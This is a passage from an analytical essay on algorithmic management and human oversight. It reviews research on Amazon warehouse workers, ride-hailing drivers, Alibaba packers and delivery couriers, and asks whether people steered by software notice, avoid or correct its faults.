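The managers may well have been right about the urgent work. But an override that protects a manager's own area can look identical to one that corrects the software, and a manager who is protecting their area may sincerely believe they are correcting the software. To tell the difference, somebody would have to check how losing those staff affected the rest of the warehouse.

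### What managers elsewhere report

Amazon is an extreme case, and most managers who work with such software have milder versions. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the US, 90 percent of the managers said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. These figures include simple scheduling software as well as AI, so they do not mean that most American workplaces resemble a fulfilment centre.

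Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28 percent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Twenty-seven percent could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share thought it did not adequately protect workers' health. A manager who cannot follow the logic can still reject a recommendation that looks absurd, but will find it much harder to judge one that looks surprising, because the software may be wrong or may be using information the manager lacks.

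Yet 60 percent said the tools had improved their decisions. They mentioned having more information and autonomy, and deciding faster. Both findings can be true, since a tool can be useful on most days and baffling on others. But these are managers' opinions of their own decisions, and the survey did not test whether the decisions got better. If a tool steers a manager's attention towards what it measures, the manager may feel better informed while overlooking what it leaves out. The 27 percent figure has a similar weakness, because a manager who has misunderstood the software will not report being unable to follow it.

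Nearly 90 percent of managers said their firms had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits, a complaints channel or consultation with workers. The OECD adds that more research is needed on whether these measures work.

### Tricks that keep the rate up

Warehouse workers have less power than managers, but they have found many ways to work around the system. They call these "tricks". Some tricks raise the recorded rate, for example handling the easy items first, getting the software to replace a route with widely scattered stops, or changing the order of scans so that the work looks faster. Others give workers a little rest. Neighbours may cover for each other so that a short absence does not show up, and people sit on cases of water because their workstations have no chairs.

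Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as work games, the contests that Burawoy saw machine operators make out of their piece rates, and sort them into three kinds of resistance:

- In active consenting-resistance, workers accept the aim of keeping the rate up but exploit weaknesses in the system to do it.
- In passive consenting-resistance, they quietly break a workplace rule, such as the ban on taking breaks at a workstation, while keeping up their rate.
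- In non-consenting resistance, they avoid the managed work altogether, for example by hiding in the restroom or faking their location to clock in.

Most of the tricks are of the first kind, so they largely serve management's interest in high productivity. The researchers gave this as one reason for publishing them, since they thought Amazon was unlikely to act against methods that helped it reach its own targets.

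A high recorded rate does not always mean more work was done. When one picker gets rid of a scattered route, the software gives it to somebody else, who has to walk just as far. Other tricks do save effort, and one interviewee pointed out that without them pickers would keep making the same trips back and forth because the computer told them to. That worker had found a real flaw in the software, and a manager would presumably want to know about it. But the workers best placed to find such flaws can have good reasons to keep them secret, since reporting one means giving up a private advantage, and they may fear that the target will rise once everybody works faster.

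It is less clear that the tricks show consent. The researchers follow Burawoy in arguing that people accept a game's rules while they play it. But the operators Burawoy studied had secure jobs, whereas a picker who expects to lose their job for falling below a certain rate will try to stay above it whatever they think of the rule.

Cheon and Erickson found little collective action. Workers shared tricks online but mostly used them alone. The researchers suggest that individual rates and Amazon's opposition to unions and strikes may both contribute to this. Workers who complained together might get a fault fixed, instead of each using a trick to cope with it for one shift.

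### Games on the screen

Amazon has also designed games for its workers. A report carried by NDTV describes MissionRacer, PicksInSpace, Dragon Duel and CastleCrafter, with simple graphics like those of early Nintendo games. Pickers and shelf stockers complete tasks in the games by moving real goods, and they compete to do so faster. In 2021 Amazon was offering such games in at least 20 US states, according to Vice's *Amazon Is Expanding Its Dystopian Games for Warehouse Workers*, which draws on reporting by The Information. Playing is optional, and the rewards include virtual narwhals and dinosaurs.

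Like the rate display, the games direct workers' attention to speed, but they make it more fun. These reports do not test whether people who are racing a colleague notice fewer faults, nor do they establish that players work faster. In at least one warehouse, workers used their high scores to press managers for extra "Swag Bucks", a company currency that buys Amazon-branded clothes and stickers.

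### Larger studies of Amazon's workers

Interviews with a wider group of 46 Amazon warehouse workers across the US also suggest a mixture of pressure and willing cooperation (Vallas, Johnston and Mommadova, 2022, *Prime suspect*). The researchers found highly coercive control, which they call techno-economic despotism, meaning that Amazon applies algorithmic technology to people whose employment is precarious. But Amazon also won many workers' consent through other forms of control, including appeals to shared values. Vallas and colleagues think the combination works because different methods appeal to workers in different positions. This may be why some workers resent a system that others in the same warehouse are content with.

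The best source of figures is a survey by Gutelius and Pinto, of the University of Illinois Chicago. Between April and August 2023, they collected usable answers from 1,484 frontline workers at 451 facilities in 42 states. They recruited through Facebook advertisements, screened out managers, and included a fake warehouse code among the options to catch fraudulent responses. They weighted the results to match Amazon's workforce by gender, ethnicity and race. Weighting cannot correct for every difference between workers who answered the advertisements and those who ignored them, and workers with a grievance may have been more eager to take part.

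Gutelius and Pinto compared their results with another survey, which covered hourly warehouse workers in general:

| Happens always or most of the time | Amazon | Warehouse workers in general |
|---|---|---|
| Technology can tell if they are not actively working | 77% | 47% |
| Technology measures their speed in detail | 72% | 58% |
| The company ranks their pace against co-workers' | 58% | 46% |

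The two surveys offered slightly different answer choices, so the smaller gaps between their results are less reliable. But monitoring is clearly common across the industry, and Amazon's workers notice more of it.

Survey respondents disagreed about why the company uses electronic monitoring. Forty-five percent said it was mainly to control or discipline workers, and 36 percent said it was mainly to help workers develop their skills. Among respondents with more than three years at the company, 52 percent chose control or discipline. People may become more critical as they learn how the system works, but each respondent was surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether anyone's view changed.

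The pace also affects what workers feel able to do, and 44 percent said they could not take breaks when they needed to. Of those who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, 53 percent had been injured at Amazon, compared with 26 percent of those who never felt it. The pressure may cause injuries, but an injury can also make the same rate harder to reach, and some jobs are both faster and more dangerous than others. Most workers, 61 percent, said they could meet the required rate without risking their safety or health.

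The findings on reporting bear most directly on oversight. Three-quarters of the workers said they felt free to report health and safety concerns, which suggests that most were not too frightened to speak. But workers who had been hurt, and so had more to report, were less likely to say this. The share was 81 percent among workers who had never been injured at Amazon, 67 percent among those who had, and 61 percent among those who said the job had harmed their physical health.

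Roughly a third of injured workers had not reported their injury. Among the 179 who explained why, 53 percent said the injury was not serious, 25 percent feared negative consequences and 23 percent did not expect to get help. Nine percent did not want to spoil their own or their team's clean safety record, so a measure meant to encourage safety had given them a reason to hide an injury.

This silence may help explain why official injury figures are much lower. Amazon reported 6.7 injuries per 100 workers for 2022, whereas 31.6 percent of the survey's respondents with a year or less at the company said they had been injured there. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the law does not require companies to record every injury that a worker remembers. Some of the difference may also arise after workers report an injury. Of the injured workers who described what they did next,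 64 percent told a supervisor or the company, and 3 percent went directly to a government safety agency.

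## The view that steered people stop checking

In the most pessimistic view of oversight, a driver who never checks the fare because the app seems to treat them well is a bigger concern than one who sees that the fare is wrong but says nothing for fear of losing their account. If an app can produce the willing cooperation that Burawoy found among machine operators, the company has no need to threaten drivers or hide the complaints form, because drivers can be free to object and still see no reason to. The same concern applies to AI if people prefer systems that flatter them.

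Much of the evidence for this view comes from Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, who worked part-time as a driver for three years while studying other drivers.

### Playing for ratings and playing for money

In *"Making Out" While Driving*, Cameron asked how people find meaning in a job with no managers or colleagues to talk to. Between 2016 and 2019 she spent 160 hours driving in a large city on the US East Coast, and she kept notes on 112 rides she took as a passenger. She also interviewed 63 drivers in 23 North American cities, and interviewed many of them again in later years. She gives the total as 136 interviews, but her figures for the three rounds (63, 44 and 36) add up to 143. All but one of the drivers needed the money for essentials such as utility bills.

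Some drivers played what Cameron calls the relational game, in which they tried to give passengers a good ride and kept score with the app's ratings and compliments. They handed out water and snacks, decorated their cars and comforted people who had just been through a break-up. They did not report earning more in tips than other drivers. One spent two months trying to raise a rating from 4.8 to 4.9 for fun. Another scrolled through more than fifty compliments on his phone during the interview.

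The ratings constantly confirmed to these drivers that they were winning. The ratings covered only their dealings with passengers, but the drivers tended to trust the rest of the app too. They went where it suggested and took the rides it offered, in one case 98 or 99 percent of them. One driver reasoned that the company "has figured all that stuff out". The drivers didn't claim to understand the system, and one whom the company had ranked in the top 10 percent did not know what the ranking measured. Another had learned that the app offers drivers different bonuses but didn't mind, because the company paid what it had promised. Someone overseeing the system would want to know why the bonuses differed. Cameron argues that once these drivers had confirmed they were winning, they paid less attention to other parts of the system.

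Other drivers played the efficiency game, trying to earn as much as possible in the least time. They kept conversation short, refused detours to McDonald's and put a bag on the front seat so nobody would sit there. They could not tell from the app whether they were winning, because it showed what a trip had paid but not whether a better one had been available, and its earnings figures left out fuel, waiting time and wear on the car.

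These drivers also doubted that the app paid them correctly, so they checked. They kept spreadsheets or handwritten ledgers and logged their calls to the support line. One driver spent more than half of his nearly six hours of interviews describing his accounts. Cameron, who also drove, asked for fare corrections so often that she had a shorthand for them in her field notes. She still struggled to remember which bonus rate should have applied when the app had shown a range, such as 1.6 to 1.9 times the normal fare.

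Efficiency players often ignored the app's prompts, and a few deliberately drove away from surges. Some believed that the app was working against them. One said that whenever he was a few trips short of a bonus and needed short rides to reach it in time, the app sent him rides of about an hour. He may have been right, but neither he nor Cameron could tell whether the app was designed to do this or he was just unlucky. Drivers who distrust the app can check a great deal and still be unable to confirm their most important suspicion, that it is working against them.

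Cameron links the two attitudes to whether the app measured what the driver was trying to do. She compares her drivers with seamstresses in an earlier study, who were more likely to embrace electronic counters when the counters recorded their output accurately. Accurate feedback about one part of a system may therefore weaken oversight by making people less careful about the rest. A genuine five-star rating, for example, doesn't show whether the fare was right.

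The two groups overlap. Cameron says that most drivers mainly played one game, but she quotes at least six of them as examples of both. The driver who accepted 98 or 99 percent of rides also avoided surges and ignored the company's texts and emails. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that some drivers changed their approach with the circumstances. Trust in the app may therefore be more like a mood than a fixed trait, and the same driver may trust it on a good day and check it on a bad one.

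### A hundred small choices

Cameron's wider research on ride-hailing lasted seven years, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Micro-Choices and Games Motivate Gig Workers*. A second study, published in 2024, focuses on the choices the apps offer. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Cameron said that a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. The driver decides whether to accept the trip, whose directions to follow, whether to chat and how to rate the passenger. Cameron describes the choice as small but very real. She sees each interaction as producing consent, by which she means enthusiastic compliance with the rules.

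Some drivers follow every suggestion, hoping it will pay off. Others try to outwit the app by turning it on and off or by declining several rides in a row to push up the price. Cameron told a Knowledge at Wharton podcast about a driver in a college city who waited outside the student dorms on the day before Thanksgiving and kept declining airport trips until one that usually paid $40 paid $160. Both kinds of driver feel that they are making their own decisions, and both stay online, which is one of the company's main objectives. On this account, drivers who outwit the app are still willing participants.

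If following the prompts and gaming them both count as consent, it is hard to see what besides quitting would count against the theory. Many drivers do quit, and Cameron cites estimates of annual turnover from 40 to 70 percent.

Drivers can also stay online and still check the system. The driver outside the dorms had to understand the pricing quite well to quadruple a fare, and he would surely have noticed if the $160 had not arrived. The 2024 study is therefore better evidence that steered people keep taking part than that they stop looking for faults. It does suggest that gaming the system can change which faults they care about, because a driver who can push up prices, like a warehouse picker with a useful trick, has little reason to report the fault that makes this possible.

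*Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025), a later review of research on platform work, adds that games can be absorbing enough to crowd out other thoughts. Some drivers lost track of time while racing from one surge to the next, which they called "Mario Karting" after the video game. It is usually easy for players to see their scores but not to see how the games serve the company. The review also examines the message that platform workers are their own bosses, as in a Lyft advertisement that read "Maybe the best boss you've ever had is you". A driver who believes this might blame a bad week on their own decisions and never think to examine the app, although the review does not test whether this happens.

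Some of the workers in the review understood well how the games were affecting them. One compared the job to an addiction and described accepting Quests that "aren't worth the work". An ethnographer who drove for Lyft sometimes worked more than 50 hours a week in pursuit of a bonus, accepting rides that felt dangerous, and later published an account of it. They knew the relevant facts but found it hard to act on them, so self-control was the condition at risk, out of the four that oversight requires.

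### The argument and its weakest premise

The case for the pessimistic view can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems that steer people give them frequent small choices and regular signs that they are doing well.
2. These choices and signs make people content with the system.
3. People who are content with a system check it less, including the parts about which they get no feedback.
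4. When the people best placed to notice a fault do not check, the fault is likely to persist.

*Conclusion:* a system can weaken oversight without preventing anybody from objecting.

Ride-hailing apps clearly fit the description in premise 1. It is less certain that the signs of success cause the contentment, as premise 2 requires. Good ratings may lead drivers to trust the app, but people who are already trusting may be more drawn to playing for ratings. Cameron could not explain why a given driver played one game rather than the other. She found no connection with drivers' work history or how much they depended on the money, and she does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

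Premise 3, that contented people check less, has the least support. Cameron reports that drivers who were winning at ratings paid less attention to the rest of the system, but she did not measure whether they missed more faults. One of her most contented drivers, who called his relationship with the company "a great partnership", also said he checked after every trip that he had been paid.

To test the premise, researchers would need to know which trips the app had underpaid. They could then compare how many of those underpayments trusting and distrusting drivers caught. Drivers who keep ledgers would probably catch more of the small ones. If the app's errors were in how it allocated trips, the two groups might do equally badly, because neither can see what the app offers other drivers.

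The contented driver's trust did not last. Between his first and second interviews, the platform temporarily banned him over a passenger's complaint that Cameron considers dubious. It let him back, but he told her that he "had finally realized what type of situation he was in", and he soon left for good. This suggests that contentment can end quickly when a fault is serious and obvious. But most faults are neither, and an underpayment of 30 cents a trip might never have made him doubt the platform. When he left, the platform also lost a potential critic just as he had begun to doubt it.

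### Good reasons to be content

Contented drivers may be right to be content. Many told Cameron that they enjoyed driving, though she disliked it and had expected them to feel the same. She said on the podcast that such workers "typically have a lot of bad options", including warehouses, petrol stations and catering. One immigrant earned more from driving than he had as an overnight petrol station attendant and a catering waiter, and was helping to support two children in college. A woman with several auto-immune diseases had been without steady work for more than fifteen years. In her first year as a driver she got a credit card, then a car, then her own apartment. These gains are enough to explain her gratitude without a theory of manufactured consent.

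Cameron calls this kind of work a "good bad job", one whose real attractions mask problems such as poor insurance cover while drivers wait for a ride. In a passage quoted by the Institute for Advanced Study, she warns against reading her research as evidence that gig work is all good or all bad.

Still, a person can be right that driving beats the night shift at a petrol station and be wrong about the app's calculations, which they may never have looked into. The pessimistic view requires only that satisfaction with the job carries over into trust in the software. Some of Cameron's interviews seem to fit this view, particularly the one with the driver who did not mind that others were offered different bonuses. But he may also have reasonably concluded that he could do nothing about it.

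Drivers may also follow the prompts out of prudence. Maffie's *Visible hands*, which drew on 40 interviews and a survey of 210 ride-hailing drivers, found that platforms use gamified rewards to protect compliant drivers from market changes, while those who do not comply face more risk. A driver who accepts nearly every ride may be trying to keep that protection, whatever they think of the app. Cameron sees no concrete benefit in raising a rating from 4.8 to 4.9, but a driver who has heard that deactivations start at around 4.6 might want the extra margin.

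Cameron's interviewees probably include too many contented drivers. She met about half of them by hailing rides, and drivers who like talking to passengers are more likely to agree to an interview. By her estimate most drivers last less than six months, but hers had been driving for an average of fourteen months when she first spoke to them. She could also re-interview only those she could still reach, and drivers who had quit in disgust were presumably the hardest to find. The study shows convincingly that trusting drivers exist and how they think, but not how common they are.

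The distrustful drivers are evidence against a strong version of this view. They used the same apps and saw the same badges and prompts as the other drivers, but still distrusted the apps, and one mocked the badges and asked for cash.

People who resist steering protect oversight better when many people are checking. Suppose nine out of ten people trust a system completely. If a fault affects a thousand drivers, about a hundred of them are still suspicious enough to look for it, and a few complaints may be enough to expose it. If a company instead relies on one reviewer to approve the system's decisions, there is a 90 percent chance that the reviewer trusts it completely. The pessimistic view is therefore more worrying when oversight depends on a lone reviewer than when it depends on a large group of users, provided somebody listens to their complaints.

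### Pressure instead of consent

People may also go quiet for reasons that have little to do with contentment. In the 2026 talk on Burawoy, Minotakis argues that today's algorithmic management relies more on intense surveillance, opaque decisions and a faster pace of work, and does not produce a "consent-driven" workplace like the Chicago factory. Workers feel the pressure through insecure contracts and the threat of unemployment rather than from a foreman, as an earlier generation would have.

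In the talk, Minotakis still finds some consent among food delivery riders, who compete for the best spot near a popular restaurant and try out different ratios of accepted to declined offers. Minotakis concludes that consent and coercion form a "precarious continuum". *在數字勞動時代重訪霸權專制生產體制* (2026), a Chinese article on digital labour, likewise revisits Burawoy's category of "hegemonic despotism", in which employers combine consent with coercion and fear.

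Minotakis's argument is theoretical, with no new fieldwork, but it fits the surveys of Texas platform workers and Amazon workers. Many of the platform workers feared deactivation and some of the Amazon workers hid injuries out of fear, but these people still noticed problems.

Another part of the talk offers some support for the pessimistic view. Minotakis suggests that smartwatches and social media have accustomed people to treating algorithms as experts on their sleep, diet and health, and that people may bring the same deference to work. If so, some workers would trust the software before it had given them any badges. Minotakis adds that this trust is conditional and can turn into anger when workers realise the software serves management's aims.

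The right remedy depends on whether drivers stay silent because they are content or because they are under pressure. Suppose an app regularly underpays drivers for waiting time. A contented driver has not noticed, so a confidential complaints line would achieve nothing, though an itemised statement might help if the driver read it. A frightened driver has noticed, and may even have a ledger to prove it, so the statement would add little. That driver needs protection from deactivation and a reviewer with the authority to correct the payment. Pressure is in this respect the less serious problem for oversight, because the driver still knows about the fault and could report it if better protected.

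A regulator could start by comparing what workers say in an anonymous survey with what they report through official channels. If they describe many more problems anonymously, pressure is probably keeping them quiet. If they mention few problems in either place, they may be too content to check, or the system may be working well. Somebody would have to examine the pay records to find out which.

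## The view that steered people still find faults and push back

When Uber and Lyft were new, some women who drove at night refused male passengers whose profiles had no photo. The apps lowered these drivers' acceptance rates as they did for any other refusal. A glitch also sometimes showed drivers a request with only a few seconds left to accept it. Drivers described both problems to Lee, Kusbit and colleagues for *Working with Machines* (2015). Some emailed the company to explain a refusal, but often got no reply. Drivers found these problems during ordinary shifts, though a designer might have foreseen the first and an engineer might eventually have found the second in the logs.

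A more hopeful view of oversight is based on the experience of people who work under a system. They see it fail where nobody else is looking, use it often enough to learn many of its rules, and have good reason to study it because it affects their income. Steering can therefore make people more attentive, as it did with the drivers who kept private ledgers and the warehouse pickers who collected tricks.

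How much this helps oversight depends on what people do about a fault. They may detect it, by correctly noticing that something is wrong. They may escape it, by arranging their work so that it no longer hurts them. Or they may correct it, by getting the company to reverse a decision or repair the system. Only correction is oversight in the full sense, because a driver who avoids a bad request leaves it for the next driver.

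### How drivers work out the rules

Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers in 13 US cities and 12 passengers, and analysed 128 posts and comments from driver forums. The companies told drivers that each request went to the closest car. Drivers could roughly check this on a map that showed other drivers' cars. One driver received a request from more than ten minutes away, although three other cars had been waiting close to the passenger. The driver thought it very unlikely that all three had turned the trip down and decided that the system had misread the GPS, so the driver refused the trip. Another driver sometimes accepted pick-ups as far as 17 miles away, reasoning that few drivers were out and that their own car really was the closest.

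Möhlmann, Alves de Lima Salge and Marabelli (2023), in *Algorithm Sensemaking*, studied how Uber drivers reason about the app, using the psychologist Karl Weick's theory that people act and notice what happens (enactment), settle on an explanation (selection) and keep it for next time (retention). Möhlmann and colleagues conclude that this process helps workers keep up with the algorithm's instructions. This falls short of catching its mistakes, since a driver can learn what the app rewards without learning whether it pays correctly.

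It is hard for one driver to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Many suspect that refusing an offer makes them wait longer for the next. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that waits average eight minutes with a standard deviation of eight minutes, and that a refusal really does add two minutes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a driver would need to record about

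2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² ÷ 2² ≈ 250

waits after refusals, and another 250 after acceptances. At ten refusals a day, this would take 25 days, during which the company might change the rules. Even then the result could mislead, because drivers may refuse more offers when an area is quiet, and waits are longer in quiet areas anyway.

Twenty-five drivers could collect the same number of waits in a day if they all kept the same records. Forums bring that many drivers together, but the drivers mostly swap stories and advice. The advice seems to have been most useful on ratings. One new driver with a rating of 4.63 after 38 rides asked how to improve it and received about 50 comments within two hours. Experienced drivers suggested making a service brochure for the back seat and driving downtown in the daytime, when there were many short rides. Drivers who asked such questions often reported later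 that the advice had worked. Some of their ratings would probably have risen anyway, since a few bad scores matter less as rides add up.

Drivers who asked about surges and the assignment of trips mostly got sympathy. One driver complained about getting a request from the other side of the city when other cars were closer to the passenger, and nobody could explain it. Drivers joked about a surge area that extended into a lake, which may have been a mapping error or a crudely drawn zone. Company representatives occasionally answered questions, but newer posts soon pushed their replies out of sight.

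### Which theories were right

Lee and colleagues could compare some of the drivers' theories with other evidence. One Lyft driver believed that the app searched a wider area for passengers the longer a driver had been waiting, so he turned it off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Other drivers who received distant requests blamed a system error, or thought that drivers with higher ratings were getting the closer passengers. Lee and colleagues treat the first driver's theory as correct. If it is, some of the others were reporting a fault when the system was working as designed. The driver who blamed the GPS may have made the same mistake.

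Drivers also believed that passengers rated them too harshly, as if reviewing a film or a restaurant, where perfect scores are rare. But most of the 12 passengers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said they were more lenient with drivers than with products. These interviews were one of the few tests of the drivers' belief, and they counted against it, although people may describe themselves as more generous than they are and the passengers were not necessarily the drivers' own.

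Some food couriers had been rejecting orders in the hope that the software would raise the fee. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms, and managers confirmed that this worked.

A courier can reject an order and see within minutes whether the fee rises, but a driver who suspects that the app favours other drivers may never find out. Workers' theories are therefore most likely to be right about rules they can exploit, and less reliable about whether the system treats people fairly, which matters more for oversight.

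An experiment in an Alibaba warehouse in China, reported in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, illustrates how hard it is for workers to judge the fairness of a system that directs them. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) randomly divided pickers into two groups for 15 days. One group scanned a barcode to get each algorithm-generated list of items to collect. The other group got the lists from a person who, according to WashU Olin Business School, was secretly following the same algorithm.

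The pickers who scanned a barcode thought their assignments were about one standard deviation fairer, and they worked 15.6 to 17.9 percent more efficiently. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, there were only 50 pickers, all paid by the hour, and the gains were largest among those who cared most about fairness. A second field experiment with different workers had similar results.

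The pickers were judging the process, not the lists, which were equally difficult. That was reasonable, since a person handing out work can favour friends. But judging this way would also let a company make an unfair rule more acceptable by presenting it as a machine's output. The experiment gave no group an unfair rule, so it can't show whether pickers would have noticed one.

### Workarounds

Workers who cannot get a fault repaired can often avoid its effects. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) studied covert resistance, meaning hard-to-observe actions that undermine a company's control. It used more than 180 interviews to compare a ride-hailing company with a website for freelancers. The ride-hailing interviews come from Cameron's fieldwork with drivers who played for ratings or money, so they are not independent evidence about drivers.

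Workers had the most freedom before a job began, when the customer could not yet rate them. Drivers called passengers, supposedly to confirm a name but actually to find out the destination or judge the passenger's mood. In airport queues, some drivers made up a sob story to persuade an unwanted passenger to cancel. The driver then kept their place at the front of the queue and avoided a cancellation penalty.

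Once a trip was under way, drivers had fewer options. If a passenger seemed angry, a driver could cancel the trip just before the destination to prevent the passenger from leaving a rating. This cost the driver part of the fare and left a short gap in the insurance cover. After the trip, some drivers gave the passenger one star, hoping that two bad ratings would cancel each other out, though they did not know whether the system worked that way.

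Drivers could also file a formal dispute, but workers on both platforms saw this as a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. It worked for a driver called Andre after a passenger asked for a refund, claiming that the wrong person had taken the ride. Andre had a video of the person giving the right name and destination, and the company credited him for the trip. He got the decision corrected, but he had to film his own passengers to do it. We can't tell from this case whether the company got better at spotting false claims.

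Workarounds can also make a system's faults harder for other people to find. One freelancer who stopped making progress on a phone app offered the customer a partial refund, then withheld the code until the customer left a perfect rating. Another split one project into several contracts to collect several ratings from the same satisfied customer. Freelancers had good reason to think the ratings were arbitrary, but these tactics made them even less informative. The airport trick has a similar effect because the company records the cancellation as the passenger's fault, so an auditor who relied on those records would misidentify the problem.

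Covert tactics are also common among workers who do not join protests. *Do Women Resist?*, based on interviews with women gig workers in Indonesia, found that they were more reluctant than men to join demonstrations and wildcat strikes. Men dominate gig workers' groups there, and the groups rarely campaign on issues specific to women. Many of the women also had housework and family to look after. They still resisted by taking clients off the platform or working for several apps at once. A company or regulator that learned about problems only from protests would hear less about those that mainly affect women. Switching between apps may protect a worker's income, but the companies don't learn from it what went wrong.

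### When packers overruled the software

The best evidence that workers' disobedience can improve a system comes from another experiment at Alibaba. The company's software tells warehouse packers which box to use for an order and in what sequence to pack the items. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, or about one in 17. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, distinguish two kinds of departure:

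- In an information deviation, the packer knows something that the software does not, and so has a better solution.
- In a complexity deviation, the packer is unwilling or unable to follow the instruction exactly, or chooses not to.

According to *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), an order may be complex because it contains many items or some with unusual shapes. The software tried to minimise wasted space in the box, so it could prescribe an arrangement that was theoretically possible but fiddly to pack.

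On average, departing from the instructions seems to have slowed packers down. According to slides by Imdahl summarising the research, roughly three-quarters of the changes were to a larger box, and packing time rose by 50 percent. Changing the box may not have caused all of this delay, since awkward orders take longer to pack anyway. But a packer who tries the small box and then fetches a bigger one does lose time.

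The researchers changed the software rather than trying to make packers more obedient. They trained a model to predict which packages packers were likely to move to a larger box, and had the software prescribe a larger box for those packages from the start. For two weeks in 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. Sun and colleagues say the trial covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages.

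| Packages that the new software targeted | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Share that packers moved to a larger box | 29.5% | 23.8% |
| Average packing time | Baseline | 4.5% lower |

The new software used more cardboard, but Miller reports that it could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year. It was still far from perfect, as packers made 238 box changes for every 1,000 targeted packages, 57 fewer than before. The researchers measured the average effect on packing time, not whether each change was wise.

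Still, this was a correction, and it made the work easier even for packers who had always struggled with the small box. The packers did not have to complain, or even know why the instructions were hard to follow. Somebody with access to the records treated departures from the instructions as evidence about the software, and the company was willing to change it. Amazon might learn as much from managers who override its staffing software if it recorded what happened after each override.

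Alibaba also had an unusually easy choice, because the change saved money. If packers' behaviour had shown that the required pace was too fast, correcting it would have reduced output, and the company might have used the same records to discipline packers instead.

### How companies adapt

Delivery platforms have had more trouble with workers' tactics, which Kellogg and colleagues named "algoactivism" in 2020. Managers interviewed by Dasgupta and colleagues found these tactics hard to spot among so many transactions, and could take a week or two to see a problem. They often learned of a tactic by luck, or because so many couriers used it that it affected the platform's overall figures. A forum post about a loophole can therefore help many couriers for a while, but it can also help the company find the loophole.

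Managers then had to interpret the couriers' behaviour, and often began by asking whether the software was badly set up. But they classified the behaviour as gaming, fraud or industrial action, and none of these categories fits a courier who has found a genuine mistake. The study was specifically about resistance, so the companies may well have handled ordinary error reports elsewhere.

Couriers on one platform rejected orders so that the fees would rise, and the platform responded by introducing a maximum fee, which a manager put at £45. If couriers kept rejecting an order for more than 15 minutes, the platform told the customer that no riders were available. From the company's point of view, this corrected a fault in its pricing. But the couriers may have been rejecting the orders because the first offer was too low for the distance, and a maximum fee doesn't raise the first offer.

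Other changes dealt with plain dishonesty. Some couriers marked orders as delivered and kept the food. One manager said this had happened with about 2 percent of orders. Using a two-digit code at the customer's door more often cut this to a tenth. This helped customers, and honest couriers whom customers might otherwise have accused of theft. Platforms also used facial recognition to stop people from sharing accounts, and some punished repeat offenders with warnings, then temporary blocks, and finally permanent ones.

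Companies did not always act on what they knew. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 "nobody cared" about fraud because the business was growing. Another said that staff working on fraud clashed with the heads of national operations, who had growth targets to meet. So a fault can persist for years after a company detects it, even when it costs the company money.

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers unwittingly help to build the systems that control them, because each loophole they use gives the company a chance to close it. They therefore expect workers' room for manoeuvre to shrink. In an earlier review, *Algorithmic management in a work context* (2021), Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues likewise note that workers find ways around algorithmic control but often struggle to confront and change it. The managers were less sure that they were winning. One called it a game of "cat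 and mouse", and another said that as soon as they stopped one tactic, couriers found a new one.

Strikes are different because couriers want the company to notice them. Couriers strike by logging off together, or by staying online and rejecting every order. One manager said a strike just before Valentine's Day cost the platform "like 13k", which was "peanuts". Platforms have also prepared for strikes. When couriers are scarce, the software can remove restaurants from the app so that fewer customers place orders nobody will deliver. One company stopped updating its software during strikes, in case something broke and newspapers credited the strikers with the failure.

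These managers had reason to make their companies sound in control, and most of the people the researchers approached declined an interview. Some of the managers' other comments suggest that strikes do have an effect. They worried about how a strike would look to investors, and one admitted that no automated system could fix it. A manager at another platform said a special team met protesting couriers to find out what they needed, and in most cases tried to find common ground. A courier who quietly rejects a low fee may only prompt the company to adjust its software, whereas a strike can get couriers a meeting with somebody who can change the fee.

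## The view that checks must come from outside the system

Couriers who win a meeting with the platform still have to show what is wrong with the fee. Most of the evidence is on the company's servers, and each courier has seen only the offers on their own phone. Some people therefore want the checks to come from outside the system. They think an individual courier cannot oversee the app, so it matters little whether couriers trust it or suspect it.

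Pooled records can expose faults that no individual could find. In the earlier example, an app underpays every trip in one district by three percent. Suppose pay for similar trips normally varies by about 20 percent (one standard deviation). A driver who makes ten trips there can estimate the average only to within about 20 ÷ √10, or 6 percent, which is too imprecise to reveal the shortfall. If a hundred such drivers pool their thousand trips, the uncertainty falls to about 0.6 percent, and the drivers can detect the shortfall.

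The person who examines the records also needs separate incentives. Warehouse managers could often see why a worker's rate had dropped, but the company judged them by the same data. An outside auditor does not have that problem, although one the company pays may want to be hired again. Outsiders also need legal power, because companies seldom explain their systems voluntarily and an auditor who finds a fault cannot order the company to fix it.

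Ideally, an outsider would have an independent record, meaning evidence about a system's behaviour that the system does not produce, select or display. A passenger's bank statement would qualify, but the average take rate that Uber shows its drivers each week would not, because Uber calculates it and decides what to leave out.

### An audit built from drivers' data

People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford used this right to audit Uber. They spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests data on behalf of gig workers who have signed an affidavit. Uber typically answered a request with 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them spreadsheets from different parts of its internal systems.

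The researchers consulted Uber's guidance, drivers' weekly earnings reports, and the drivers themselves to work out what the columns meant. They removed names and other direct identifiers before combining the records, which covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

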